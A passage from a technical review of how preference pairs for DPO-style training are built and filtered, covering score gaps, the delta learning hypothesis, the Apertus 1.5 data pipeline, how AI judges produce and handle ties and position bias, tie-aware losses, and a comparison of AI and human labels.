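Devine then trained an 8-billion-parameter multilingual model on different shares of the data using ORPO, which, like DPO, learns directly from preference pairs. GPT-4 Turbo graded the models' answers on MT-Bench, a chat test, in six languages. Devine also ran Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test with fixed answers, in twelve languages.

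| Prompts used | Number | MT-Bench (out of 10) | Belebele (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 0 | 7.42 | 66.4 |
| All | 2,714 | 7.71 | 53.5 |
| Most consistent 75% | 2,018 | 7.78 | 66.2 |
| Most consistent 50% | 1,350 | 7.91 | 60.2 |
| Most consistent 25% | 674 | 7.84 | 66.9 |

Training on a random half of the prompts gave lower MT-Bench scores in every language than training on the most consistent half, so the benefit didn't come just from using less data. But the filter also changed the mix of languages, keeping 56 of 86 Vietnamese prompts and only 27 of 94 Spanish ones. The reading scores fall, rise and fall again as the share of data changes, which suggests a lot of variation between training runs. Repeated ranking also can't catch a mistake that the judge makes every time.

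### How far apart the two answers should be

A developer can also filter pairs by the gap between their two scores. In *AIR*, training on pairs with a gap of 2 or 3 gave results 1.29 points better on average than training on pairs with a gap of 1, and 5.42 points better than training on pairs with a gap of 4 or more. These results support TeleChat2's two-point minimum and suggest a maximum as well. Gaps of 0 and 1 were the most common, so the minimum alone removes much of the data.

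The level of the scores mattered more than the gap. Among pairs with similar gaps, such as 9 and 7 or 3 and 1, training on those whose chosen answer scored 8 or 9 produced a policy 9.35 points better than training on those whose chosen answer scored 6 or less. The two groups may also differ in their prompts, since hard prompts tend to produce low scores.

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a policy can learn from two answers that are both worse than its own, as long as the chosen answer is better than the rejected one. Their simplest experiment used a model that wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. Training it to imitate answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. Training it with DPO to prefer three headings over two raised the average to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the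 preference lowered the average to 1.1.

The preference pairs trained the model toward the traits that distinguished preferred responses from rejected ones, but didn't limit how far it moved in that direction. This could help the model surpass its training examples, but it could just as easily lead it to exaggerate a harmless difference in length or layout.

For a realistic test, Geng and colleagues used the same policy as *AIR* and the prompts from Tülu 3, the preference dataset made by the policy's developers. That dataset contains answers from much larger models, and scoring them with GPT-4o cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues instead used answers from two small models and, without a judge, assumed that the larger model's answer was better.

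| Source of the pairs | Chosen model's own average | Policy's average after training |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3 data | – | 63.0 |

The averages cover 11 benchmarks. The best small pairing matched the expensive data, although GPT-4o rated its chosen answers 3.98 out of 5, compared with 4.44 for those in the expensive data. But the Qwen 3B model is weak only on average. It scored 63.1 on a mathematics benchmark where the policy scored 31.2, so the policy could have learned mathematics from it. The Llama pairs are clearer evidence because they raised the policy's score on school mathematics from 76.0 to 81.5, even though the model that wrote the chosen answers scored only 75.7.

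Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the claim for a simple classifier. Each model is an arrow of length 1, the correct classifier is another arrow θ*, and a model's skill α is the cosine of the angle between them. If c is the better teacher and r the worse one, then

(θ_c − θ_r) · θ* = α_c − α_r

With teacher skills of 0.3 and 0.1, the difference is 0.2, so moving towards the better teacher and away from the worse one leads towards the correct answer, even for a student whose skill is already 0.6. The proof also requires that the teachers' errors not reinforce the student's. This is likely in a space with many dimensions if the errors are unrelated, but language models learn from much of the same text and may make the same errors. If two small models both recommend ibuprofen to a patient on warfarin, a student can't learn from the difference between their answers that the combination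 raises the risk of bleeding.

### Testing the hypothesis against the other results

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues instead that the quality of the chosen answers limits what DPO can achieve, and that making the rejected answers worse adds little once they are clearly worse than the chosen ones. On this view, large quality gaps between the two help mainly because they tend to come with better chosen answers.

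Geng and colleagues tested both factors by training on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used GPT-4o to measure the average gap between the answers on a five-point scale. The policy improved as the gap grew to about 0.55, then levelled off. Improving the chosen answers also helped, but only until they were about as good as the policy's own. Two pairings, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, made the policy worse than it had been before training. In both cases, DPO lowered the probability of both the chosen and the rejected answers. Geng and colleagues suspect that when both answers are much better than the policy's own, training pushes it away from good behaviour.

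These results fit the *AIR* scores better than they first appear to. The untrained policy's own answers averaged 6.69 in *AIR*, so a chosen answer that scored 6 or less was worse than the policy's average answer. Training on such pairs worked poorly in *AIR*. Similarly, the 1.5B model's answers were far worse than the policy's and gave the smallest gain in the table above. A chosen answer apparently needs to be roughly as good as the policy's own, and above that level the size of the gap between the two answers in a pair matters more. The hypothesis holds in this limited form, at least for general benchmarks.

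Geng and colleagues also had GPT-4o relabel their best dataset. GPT-4o agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of pairs. Training on its labels instead lowered the average score slightly, from 63.4 to 62.9, but raised the score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 57.7 to 62.4. A judge may therefore help on questions of fact even when it doesn't raise the overall average.

It is less clear whether pairing by size works beyond DPO. Geng and colleagues also succeeded with SimPO, a closely related method. But *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) paired Qwen models of 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters and found a benefit only with DPO. Their alternative trains a reward model as the data comes in and uses it to predict each candidate answer's score and how uncertain that prediction is. One version sends the judge only the two answers whose scores could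 plausibly be furthest apart. With a pool of 30 models, finding the best and worst answers outright would require judging all 30. Melikidze and colleagues matched or beat older methods with as little as one-sixth of the labelled data.

### Answers from the policy and from other models

Which model wrote an answer can matter as much as the answer's score. He et al. got the best results by pairing one answer from the policy with one from another model. These mixed pairs beat pairs written entirely by other models by 1.38 points and pairs written entirely by the policy by 2.56 points.

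The mixture worked best when either source could supply the chosen answer. Training on ordinary mixed pairs gave an average score of 29.39 across three benchmarks. The average fell to 23.37 when the policy's answer was always chosen, and to 15.88 when it was always rejected, slightly below the untrained policy's 16.87. He et al. suggest that the policy learns to recognise the source of an answer instead of its quality. When the policy's answer is always rejected, DPO also keeps lowering the probability of the policy's own way of writing.

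A revision pipeline can easily create this pattern. If the policy writes every original and a stronger model writes every revision, the policy's version will almost always lose. This arrangement doesn't always fail. *Anyprefer* reported a large improvement even though the policy's answer lost in all of its medical image pairs. A developer would still be wise to keep some pairs in which the policy's answer wins.

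### Apertus 1.5 as a large documented run

Apertus 1.5, a 2026 model from the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the supercomputing centre CSCS, applies many of these ideas on a much larger scale. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes its preference data in unusual detail. The team gave 259,922 prompts to 24 models with 0.5 to 675 billion parameters and obtained about 6.2 million answers.

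Qwen3-235B rated each completion from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. Each rating was a separate request, for a total of almost 25 million. The final score was the average of the four ratings, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring completions for each prompt formed a pair. After the team removed prompts that overlapped with tests or had very long texts, 245,898 pairs remained.

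The correlations between the four ratings ranged from 0.838 to 0.916. Some of this correlation is expected, because a strong model tends to score well on every aspect and a hard prompt lowers every score. Xu and colleagues removed both effects from a similar dataset rated by the same judge. For each aspect, they subtracted the prompt's average and the model's average from each score, then added back the overall average. The correlations fell from between 0.749 and 0.849 to between 0.641 and 0.748.

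Xu and colleagues concluded that one aspect could replace all four, and used helpfulness alone in a later stage of training. That seems reasonable for general chat but riskier for expert answers. On the part of a judging test where style and substance conflict most, Qwen3-235B picked the better answer 80.4% of the time when it rated truthfulness and 67.9% when it rated helpfulness. The two ratings ought to differ on answers like the ibuprofen advice in the warfarin example, which is fluent and practical but dangerous.

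The pairing rule produced an average score gap of 3.77 out of a possible 4 between chosen and rejected answers. Among chosen answers, 86.5% scored at least 4.9, while 96.7% of rejected answers scored below 2. Three small models wrote 73% of the rejected answers, and Qwen models wrote 76% of the chosen ones. The judge wrote 21.6% of the chosen answers, and Xu and colleagues say they can't rule out that it favoured its own work. However, it gave the highest average score to the larger Qwen3.5-397B.

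The final models' results don't isolate the effect of these pairs. The 8-billion-parameter model didn't train on them and instead used online DPO, in which the policy writes new answers during training and a judge immediately picks the best and worst. The 70-billion-parameter model trained on the stored pairs first and then with online DPO. Over the whole process, the smaller model's average rose from 49.3% to 54.8% and the larger one's from 55.3% to 61.2%.

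A separate experiment on the 70-billion-parameter model compares the two kinds of training from the same starting point:

| Measure | Before | Stored pairs only | Online DPO only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average (%) | 54.0 | 56.1 | 55.5 |
| Chat (%) | 19.5 | 39.5 | 24.2 |
| Tool use (%) | 43.5 | 52.7 | 47.2 |
| Instruction following (%) | 88.5 | 84.1 | 88.5 |
| Knowledge (%) | 59.4 | 56.4 | 61.7 |
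| Mathematics (%) | 35.7 | 34.2 | 36.0 |
| Average length (tokens) | 253 | 501 | 231 |

Training on the stored pairs doubled both the chat score and the length of the answers, but knowledge, mathematics and instruction following got worse. AI judges produced the chat scores, so the largest gain was on the measure closest to the training signal. Tool use also improved, though, which suggests that the model learned more than how to score well with AI judges.

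For online training, Xu and colleagues replaced the 235-billion-parameter judge with the newer Qwen3.6-27B. When both rated helpfulness, the smaller judge scored higher on JudgeBench (84.0% against 77.5%), RM-Bench (83.3% against 79.3%) and RewardBench 2 (76.5% against 76.1%). A developer therefore can't choose a judge by parameter count alone. Size may still matter, since the models come from different generations and the larger one uses only 22 billion of its parameters for each token.

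### Where results depend on the model and the test

Across the experiments, careful selection can make up for a smaller dataset. The results also suggest that swapping one capable judge for another often changes less than changing the pairs. Findings on very large gaps are mixed. They hurt the policy in *AIR*, made little difference for Geng and colleagues, and dominated the Apertus data. Xu and colleagues cite *ActiveUltraFeedback* as finding best-against-worst pairing the strongest rule, but in that paper Melikidze and colleagues rank their own two selective methods above the older rules. The Apertus ablations vary the training settings and the judge but not the size of the gap, so they can't show whether large gaps help or hurt.

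Some of the disagreement may come from the training settings. In one sweep on an earlier Apertus model with 8 billion parameters, the average gain ranged from zero to 5.5 points depending on β and the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. *AIR* used the same settings throughout, which makes its comparisons fair, but a different β might have suited the pairs with large gaps better. Settings also don't always transfer between models. The best online settings for the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model cut an older 70-billion-parameter model's coding score from 60.5% to 44.3%, while a lower learning rate and a higher β kept it at about 60%.

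*SP2DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave each pair its own β. Language models rated the size of the difference between the two answers and how confident they were in the label, both from 0 to 1, and the product of the ratings set β between 0.03 and 0.3. If both ratings were 0.9 for the warfarin pair, its β would be 0.25. A pair with a small stylistic difference, rated 0.1 for size and 0.5 for confidence, would get a β of 0.04, so at the start of training the warfarin pair would push the policy about six times as hard. On nearly 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs, the method had a higher win rate, adjusted for answer length, than ordinary DPO with a tuned β for two of four base models.

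The choice of benchmark matters just as much. He, Zhang and colleagues added their improvements one after another, with 14,000 pairs each time:

| Data used, with each change added to the last | Average of five tests | ArenaHard (GPT-4 judges) | Eurus (mostly checkable answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 34.03 | 13.8 | 55.77 |
| Judge scores two answers together | 40.37 | 30.2 | 56.81 |
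| Judge scores one answer at a time | 42.15 | 33.8 | 57.79 |
| Moderate score gap | 42.60 | 33.8 | 57.48 |
| Higher-scoring answers | 43.96 | 35.4 | 57.96 |
| Policy and outside answers mixed | 44.61 | 36.8 | 58.11 |
| Prompts with low score variance | 45.68 | 38.9 | 58.38 |

Together, the five changes added 5.31 points to the average. The gain was 7.6 points on the three tests that GPT-4 models grade and 1.9 points on the two that rely mainly on checkable answers.

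## Why AI judges so often declare a tie, and what can be done with tied pairs

The training runs described so far used pairs with a winner. AI judges often declare a tie instead, sometimes in more than half of their comparisons, and developers usually discard those pairs. Whether they should depends on the reason for the tie. The two answers may be equally good, or the judge may have missed a difference that an expert would notice at once.

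### Equal scores, declared ties and reversals

A judge that scores answers one at a time produces a tie whenever two answers get the same score. It might give both the bleeding warning and the ibuprofen advice 8 out of 10, because each looks clear and helpful on its own, but still choose the warning if it saw the two together.

An AI judge comparing two answers can declare a tie if its instructions allow it, but judges differ widely in how often they do. In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) used two large open models to identify pairs of equally good answers in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of more than 160,000 preference pairs. Llama 3 70B labeled 847 pairs as ties (roughly 0.5%), and Qwen2 72B labeled 3,553 (roughly 2%).

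Judges can also contradict themselves. Their choice may depend partly on which answer comes first, a tendency called position bias. Careful developers therefore run every comparison twice, with the answers swapped, and count the pair as a tie if the winner changes. Suppose a judge picks answer A with probability 0.8 when A comes first and 0.5 when A comes second. If the two calls are independent, there are four possible outcomes:

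| Outcome | Probability | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A wins in both orders | 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% | A |
| B wins in both orders | 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% | B |
| Whichever answer comes first wins | 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% | Tie |
| Whichever answer comes second wins | 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% | Tie |

Half the pairs end in a tie, but the judge picks A in 80% of the rest. With a single call per pair and the answers in random order, it would pick A only 65% of the time.

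Most of these ties come from the judge's uncertainty, and few come from position bias. A judge with no position bias that picked response A 65% of the time in either order would still contradict itself on 45.5% of pairs (2 × 0.65 × 0.35).

The calculation changes if the judge always gives the same verdict on the same prompt. Suppose A is the better answer in every pair, and the judge picks A in 80% of pairs when A comes first and in 50% when it comes second. The tie rate could then be anywhere from 30% to 70%, depending on how often the judge picks A in both orders.

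### How often judges tie

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured how often an AI judge gives two answers the same score. GPT-5 scored several answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. It could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and 66.5% of the comparisons between similar answers were ties. The reference scores that came with the dataset tied in only 16.1% of these comparisons.

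The small number of possible scores can't explain the ties alone. If GPT-5 had spread its scores evenly and independently over 20 values, two answers would have tied 5% of the time. But 74% of the variation in its scores was between prompts, so answers to the same prompt tended to get similar scores.

Tie rates depend heavily on the answers being compared. Landesberg found rates between 19% and 37% on three other datasets. The rate was 69% in a small test with 24 prompts and a different judge, where all four answers to each prompt came from one model, as they do in many preference pipelines.

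In *ZooWork-ShopRanker*, Xue, Liu and Hu (2026) were building a model that ranks products for online shoppers, so they used pairs of products instead of written answers. Three judges from different companies compared 23,000 pairs that were next to each other in an existing search ranking. Each judge saw each pair in both orders and counted as undecided if it declared a tie or changed its choice. All three were undecided on 12,350 pairs, and judges named different winners on another 139. That left 10,511 usable pairs, or 45.7%.

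The judges had very different thresholds for reaching a decision. Gemma 4 31B decided 43.0% of the pairs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 30.8%, and Qwen3.5-122B only 8.5%. If their indecision had been independent, all three would have been undecided on about 36% of the pairs. The actual figure was 54%, so they tended to be undecided on the same pairs of products. Many of these pairs were probably close, as expected of neighbours in a ranking. But the count combines declared ties with reversals, so we can't tell from it how many pairs the judges considered equal.

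In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters chose which of two passages better answered a search query. The models could not abstain, so every tie was a case where a model changed its choice when the order of the passages was swapped. Human assessors had already graded one passage higher, so every pair had a correct answer. The listed tie rates run from 24% to 45%, although the lowest looks like a misprint, since the accuracies beside it imply about 30%. When a model chose the same passage in both orders, it was right 85% to 93% of the time. Even when one passage was among the best for the query and the other was irrelevant, the models changed their choice on nearly a third of pairs.

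The models that declared ties most often were also the most accurate on the remaining pairs. On queries from 2019, Qwen declared a tie on 45% of pairs and was right on 93% of the rest, while Llama declared a tie on 32% and was right on 85% of the rest. If a coin toss had settled every tie, both would have been right about 73% of the time, so a high tie rate alone does not mean a model is a bad judge.

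### What developers lose with the ties

Discarding ties leaves less training data, and the loss can grow during training. To find useful new pairs, Xue and colleagues picked the products that their ranking model scored most nearly equal and sent them to the judges. The share of these pairs that received a clear, agreed label fell from 26% to 6%. By then, the closest pairs were mostly two good products or two bad ones, and the judges couldn't tell which was better either.

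In reinforcement learning, ties can waste a whole prompt. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for role-playing chatbots in which the policy writes several answers, a judge compares them in pairs, and the trainer treats a pair as tied and drops it if the winner depends on which answer the judge sees first. If all the pairs tie, the prompt has no effect on that training step. With eight answers in four pairs and a tie rate of 50%, this would happen to about one prompt in sixteen if ties are independent.

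The surviving pairs are also easier than the original set. The models that Yu and colleagues tested declared ties more often when the two passages were closer in quality. In the ShopRanker data, every ranking system that Xue and colleagues tested was 20 to 26 percentage points less accurate on pairs where only one judge had picked a winner than on pairs where all three had. A strict filter would keep only the unanimous pairs, so a policy trained on them would see few examples of the fine distinctions that may matter most in expert work.

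Some filtering still helps, as Devine's repeated-ranking experiment showed, so the developer has to trade cleaner labels against a narrower range of pairs.

Keeping the ties and picking winners at random avoids this narrowing but adds noise. If 40% of pairs are ties and the judge is right on 90% of the others, random picks lower the accuracy of the whole set to 74%. Developers have sometimes assigned winners to tied pairs without deliberately choosing at random. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a widely used version of UltraFeedback. GPT-4 gave 8.5 to two answers that both describe Ninette de Valois as a dancer, a choreographer and the founder of the Royal Ballet, but the dataset marks one as chosen and the other as rejected.

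Using a visible feature to break ties is riskier than breaking them at random. When Landesberg adjusted the judges' scores for answer length, this broke the ties and slightly improved the selected answers. But among pairs with different scores, the share ranked correctly fell by 3.7 percentage points, because length is a poor guide to quality.

### Comparing answers instead of scoring them

The most direct remedy for equal scores is to show the judge both answers. Landesberg had GPT-5 do this for 7,000 pairs that it had also scored one answer at a time, with "tie" as a permitted verdict:

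| Measure | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement with the reference when the judge chose | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Share of the possible gain over random choice | 21.1% | 61.2% |

The last row compares the quality of the answers the judge selected with the quality of those a perfect judge would have selected. About 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer, which makes both methods look better than they would on close pairs alone.

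In 3,662 pairs, about seven in eight of all ties, GPT-5 gave the two answers equal scores when it rated them separately, but the reference scores favored one. When it saw both answers together, it chose one in 97.9% of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy was 66.3% when the reference scores were close and 94.1% when they were far apart. GPT-5 could therefore tell many of these answers apart, even though it had scored them equally.

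The 3.9% appears to cover only the ties that GPT-5 declared. A second run with the answers swapped would probably turn some of its choices into ties, especially on the closest pairs.

A stricter test gave the opposite result. Landesberg had two judges pick the best of four answers, using either four separate scores or all six pairwise comparisons. GPT-4.1-mini achieved 26.2% of the possible gain with separate scores and 12.3% with comparisons. GPT-5 achieved 79.8% and 68.6%. The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens. These tests had only 100 and 40 prompts, and GPT-5 had achieved only 21.0% with separate scores in the main best-of-four experiment, so the results are hard to reconcile. The tests still show that a judge can produce fewer ties without making better choices.

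The *AIR* experiments support the same conclusion, since scoring each response separately produced the better policy there even though it normally causes more ties. A developer with plenty of other pairs may lose little by discarding the ties. Direct comparison is more attractive when prompts are scarce, as they often are in specialist fields, or when the tied pairs contain differences that the policy needs to learn.

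### Getting finer scores from the same judge

A longer scale seems like an obvious way to reduce ties. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, tested 12 judges on answers to 5,000 prompts, using a scale of 1 to 5 and a scale of 1 to 10. GPT-4 had already marked one answer to each prompt as better. All 12 judges tied less often on the longer scale, but the quality of the extra choices varied, as these examples show:

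| Judge | Ties, 1–5 | Ties, 1–10 | Right order, 1–5 | Right order, 1–10 | Wrong order, 1–5 | Wrong order, 1–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 42.5% | 27.1% | 50.1% | 61.2% | 7.4% | 11.7% |
| Phi-4 | 62.2% | 39.7% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 8.4% | 17.6% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 69.0% | 33.8% | 16.9% | 34.3% | 14.1% | 31.9% |

The longer scale raised Llama's share of correct choices by 11.1 percentage points and its share of wrong ones by 4.3. For InternLM, correct choices rose by 17.4 points and wrong ones by 17.8, which is no better than tossing a coin for each tie. GPT-5 used only about 20 values on a scale of 0 to 100, which also suggests that longer scales soon stop helping.

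More information is available just before the judge writes its score. At that point, a language model has a probability for each number it might write next, and a developer can use all of them to calculate an expected score:

expected score = Σ k · P(k)

In this formula, k is each number on the scale, and P(k) is the probability that the judge writes k. Suppose the probabilities of 3, 4 and 5 are 0.35, 0.60 and 0.05 for one answer and 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30 for another. The most likely score is 4 for both, so the judge would usually declare a tie, but the expected scores are 3.7 and 4.2. Unlike a sampled score, the expected score is also the same every time. Even the most consistent judges in the study gave their most common score only 70% to 80% of the time.

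Girrbach and colleagues compared expected scores with ordinary written scores on ten sets of pairs, breaking ties in the written scores by coin toss. They also trained probes, small classifiers that predict quality from the judge's internal activations.

| Judge | Written score, 1–10 | Expected score | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selene-1 70B | 78% | 82% | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | not tested |
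| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 79–80% |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% |
| Prometheus-v2 7B | 66% | 0% | 73% |

Expected scores helped three of the five judges. They made Qwen3 14B worse because its probabilities were a poor guide to quality. Prometheus, a model trained specifically as a judge, failed entirely because it didn't follow the instruction to write only a number. Probes worked for both, but they need labelled pairs for training. A developer should therefore test expected scores on the particular judge before relying on them. Expected scores also helped the same three judges less on MT-Bench, where the labels came from people, with gains of only 2 to 3 percentage points.

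Averaging several sampled scores also gives finer scores. When Landesberg averaged five scores from GPT-5 for each answer, the share of prompts with a tie for first place fell from 99% to 29%, but the judge's accuracy in picking the best answer rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Rescoring just the top two answers when their scores were close raised accuracy to 51.0%, with 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20.

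Finer scores may not produce a better policy. In the *AIR* experiments, single written scores worked better than averaged scores or scores from token probabilities, possibly because many of the pairs that finer scores separate differ too little for the label to be reliable. Requiring a minimum gap between scores might help, but it would also bring back some of the ties.

### Correcting for position

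If a judge contradicts itself because it favours one position, a developer can estimate the size of the bias and subtract it. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, add a position term to the Bradley–Terry formula. If d is the difference between the scores of A and B and b is the judge's preference for the first position, then

P(A wins when A is first) = σ(d + b)

P(A wins when A is second) = σ(d − b)

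In the earlier example, these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.5. Applying the inverse of σ gives d + b = 1.39 and d − b = 0, so d and b are both 0.69. Without the bias, the judge would prefer A with probability σ(0.69), or 0.67. A developer could use that number as a soft label, much as Anthropic did in *Constitutional AI*, instead of discarding half the pairs.

The correction can't create a preference that the judge doesn't have. Yu and colleagues found that in about 75% of the models' reversals, the model had given its choice a probability above 0.95 in both orders. If a judge gives 0.95 to whichever answer comes first, d is zero and the corrected preference is exactly one half.

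DIAL estimates a single value of b for each judge from all its comparisons, so the judge doesn't need to compare every pair in both orders. It then identifies preferences that several judges share and uses a smaller number of human comparisons to bring the result closer to human opinion. Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges. In one test, they gave five position-sensitive judges 95% of the comparisons in the same order. Methods that ignored position became much worse at predicting human choices, but DIAL remained stable. It also remained stable when they added eight artificial judges that chose only by position.

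These experiments ranked chatbots, not individual answers. Each chatbot appeared in many comparisons, so its score is much easier to estimate than that of an answer that appears only once or twice. DIAL also has no term for declared ties, which Cai and colleagues leave for future work. The position formula is useful for training data, but the benefit of the full method there is still untested.

### Training on the ties

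A developer can also keep the ties and train the model to treat the two answers as equal. The ordinary Bradley–Terry formula has no room for this, but the statisticians P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper published an extension in 1967. It requires an answer to lead by a margin α before it is likely to win:

P(A wins) = σ(d − α)

P(B wins) = σ(−d − α)

P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins)

When α = 0, ties never happen and the model reduces to the original formula. A larger α makes ties more common. Guo and colleagues used this model with α = 0.5 in TODO (tie-rank oriented direct preference optimization), so two equally good answers tie about 24% of the time. Liu, Ge and Zhu independently used it with α = log 5, or 1.61, in a method they call TDPO, where equally good answers tie 67% of the time.

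Both methods calculate the score difference d as DPO does. The loss for a pair with a winner is −log σ(d − α), and the loss for a tie is −log P(tie). If the policy favours one of two tied answers, training reduces the difference. If d is zero, the tied pair has no effect. Ordinary DPO would treat the arbitrary label as a real preference and push the two scores apart.

Liu and colleagues also prove what happens when labellers settle ties at random and a developer then fits the ordinary formula. With θ = e^α, the estimated difference is

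d̂ = d + log[(2θ + (1 + θ²)e^(−d)) / (1 + θ² + 2θe^(−d))]

The extra term always pulls the estimate towards zero. With θ = 5, a true difference of 2 becomes about 1.3. The term never reverses the order, so random tie-breaking shrinks the differences the reward model learns but doesn't teach it to prefer the worse answer. The proof doesn't cover a labeller or judge that always breaks ties the same way, for example in favour of the longer answer.

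To test TODO, Guo and colleagues trained Mistral and Llama models on sets of 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs. They counted a pair as a tie if GPT-4 had given both responses the same score, and they varied the share of ties from 0% to 30%. The table gives each model's average score on six tests of knowledge and reasoning. Before this training, Mistral averaged 69.3 and Llama 71.1.

| Share of ties | Mistral 7B, DPO | Mistral 7B, TODO | Llama 3 8B, DPO | Llama 3 8B, TODO |
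|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.2 | 71.0 | 70.8 | 71.0 |
| 10% | 70.6 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| 20% | 70.8 | 71.2 | 70.4 | 71.0 |
| 30% | 65.6 | 67.4 | 70.5 | 71.1 |

TODO beat DPO in every row, but the ties contributed little. Its largest lead came from the Mistral data without ties, so the margin α must explain it. Adding ties raised TODO's best average by only 0.2 points for Mistral and 0.1 for Llama, and Llama's final average was almost the same as its starting one.

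The evidence for training on ties is better in a test on human-labeled Chatbot Arena conversations. Guo and colleagues measured how often the trained Mistral model ranked new pairs correctly. With no ties in the training data, DPO was right on 77.5% and TODO on 76.8%. When 17% of the training pairs were ties, DPO fell to 76.3% and TODO rose to 78.5%. The differences are small but in the direction the theory predicts.

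Liu and colleagues tested TDPO on the ties that Llama and Qwen had found in HH-RLHF. They mixed the ties with other pairs in different proportions and used TDPO to train a model with 2.8 billion parameters. The judge that had not supplied the labels then compared this model with a DPO model. TDPO's win rate increased with the share of ties and was well above 50% when the data contained only ties.

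That last result is weaker than it sounds. DPO training normally starts with the policy and the reference model identical, so d is zero for every pair, and a tie then has no effect. A TDPO model trained only on ties should therefore not change. Its win shows that the starting model was better than one that DPO had trained on nearly meaningless preferences. This is a reason to remove such preferences, but not evidence that the model learned anything from the ties.

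Liu and colleagues also adapted their formula to data without recorded ties by correcting for the expected shrinkage. With this correction, the same model beat ordinary DPO in 55.8% of comparisons judged by Llama and 53.7% of those judged by Qwen. None of these experiments used specialist questions or expert evaluators.

### When a tie is the right label

A tie is correct when the difference between two answers doesn't matter for the question, as with the two descriptions of Ninette de Valois. Another example is a pair of answers that both warn the patient on warfarin about bleeding and suggest asking a pharmacist, one in a paragraph and the other in a list. A judge that must choose between them has to go by layout or wording, and the policy may then learn a preference that no physician holds.

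Two answers can also be equally bad. If both recommend ibuprofen, a label that favours the more polite one records a real difference but teaches the policy nothing about the danger. A developer would then do better to write a new answer than to choose between the two.

But a judge's failure to choose is weak evidence that two answers are equal. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, makes a similar point about human comparisons of chatbots, many of which look inconclusive because they have too few judgments. To have a 90% chance of detecting a preference that differs from an even split by δ, a researcher needs roughly 2.63/δ² judgments, not counting ties. If people prefer one chatbot 56% of the time, that is about 730 judgments. By the same rule, detecting the 65% preference in the earlier example would take about 117 calls, so two contradictory calls can't establish that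 A and B are equally good.

Calling the judge more times would measure its preference more precisely, but it wouldn't supply information the judge lacks. Forcing a choice is reasonable when the judge can detect the relevant difference but its scores are too coarse to express it, as in many of GPT-5's ties. It is much less reasonable when the choice changes with the order of the answers, because a single forced call then produces a confident label that may depend only on which answer came first.

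This suggests handling ties according to their cause. When two responses get equal scores, a developer can have the judge compare them directly in both orders and keep the result if it picks the same response each time. Pairs that the judge still can't decide can go into training as ties, or to an expert if the question is important enough.

Experts are expensive, so the developer also has to decide which prompts to send them. Landesberg simulated this choice with GPT-5 on 500 prompts, using the reference scores in place of an expert and a budget that covered a quarter of the prompts. Sending the prompts with the closest top two scores captured only 5% of the improvement available over a random selection. The top scores were nearly always tied, so the gap between them was almost no use for identifying which prompts needed an expert. Asking GPT-5 for a range around each score and sending the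 prompts with the widest ranges captured 26%.

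## Models trained on AI labels compared with models trained on human labels

Whether expert labels are worth paying for depends on how much they improve the trained model. The direct way to test this is to have people and an AI judge label the same answer pairs, train the same starting model on each set of labels, and compare the results. The best-known experiment of this kind used ordinary labellers and everyday tasks.

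### Google's comparison

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), a Google study first released in 2023, compared AI and human labels on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies in a conversation, and giving harmless ones. People had already labelled about 92,000 pairs of summaries and more than 40,000 pairs of replies for each conversation task. The researchers had a large language model, PaLM 2 Large, label the same pairs. They gave it each pair in both orders and averaged its probabilities into a soft label. They then trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, and used each to train a copy of the policy. The policies and reward models all came from the much smaller PaLM 2 Extra-Small.

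Three human raters ranked the answers to each prompt, with no ties allowed. For harmlessness, they instead marked each answer separately as harmful or harmless, because many answers were equally safe.

| Measure | Starting model | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: win rate against the starting model | – | 73% | 71% |
| The same, adjusted for length | – | 61% | 59% |
| Helpful replies: win rate against the starting model | – | 64% | 63% |
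| The same, adjusted for length | – | 61% | 61% |
| Replies that raters marked harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

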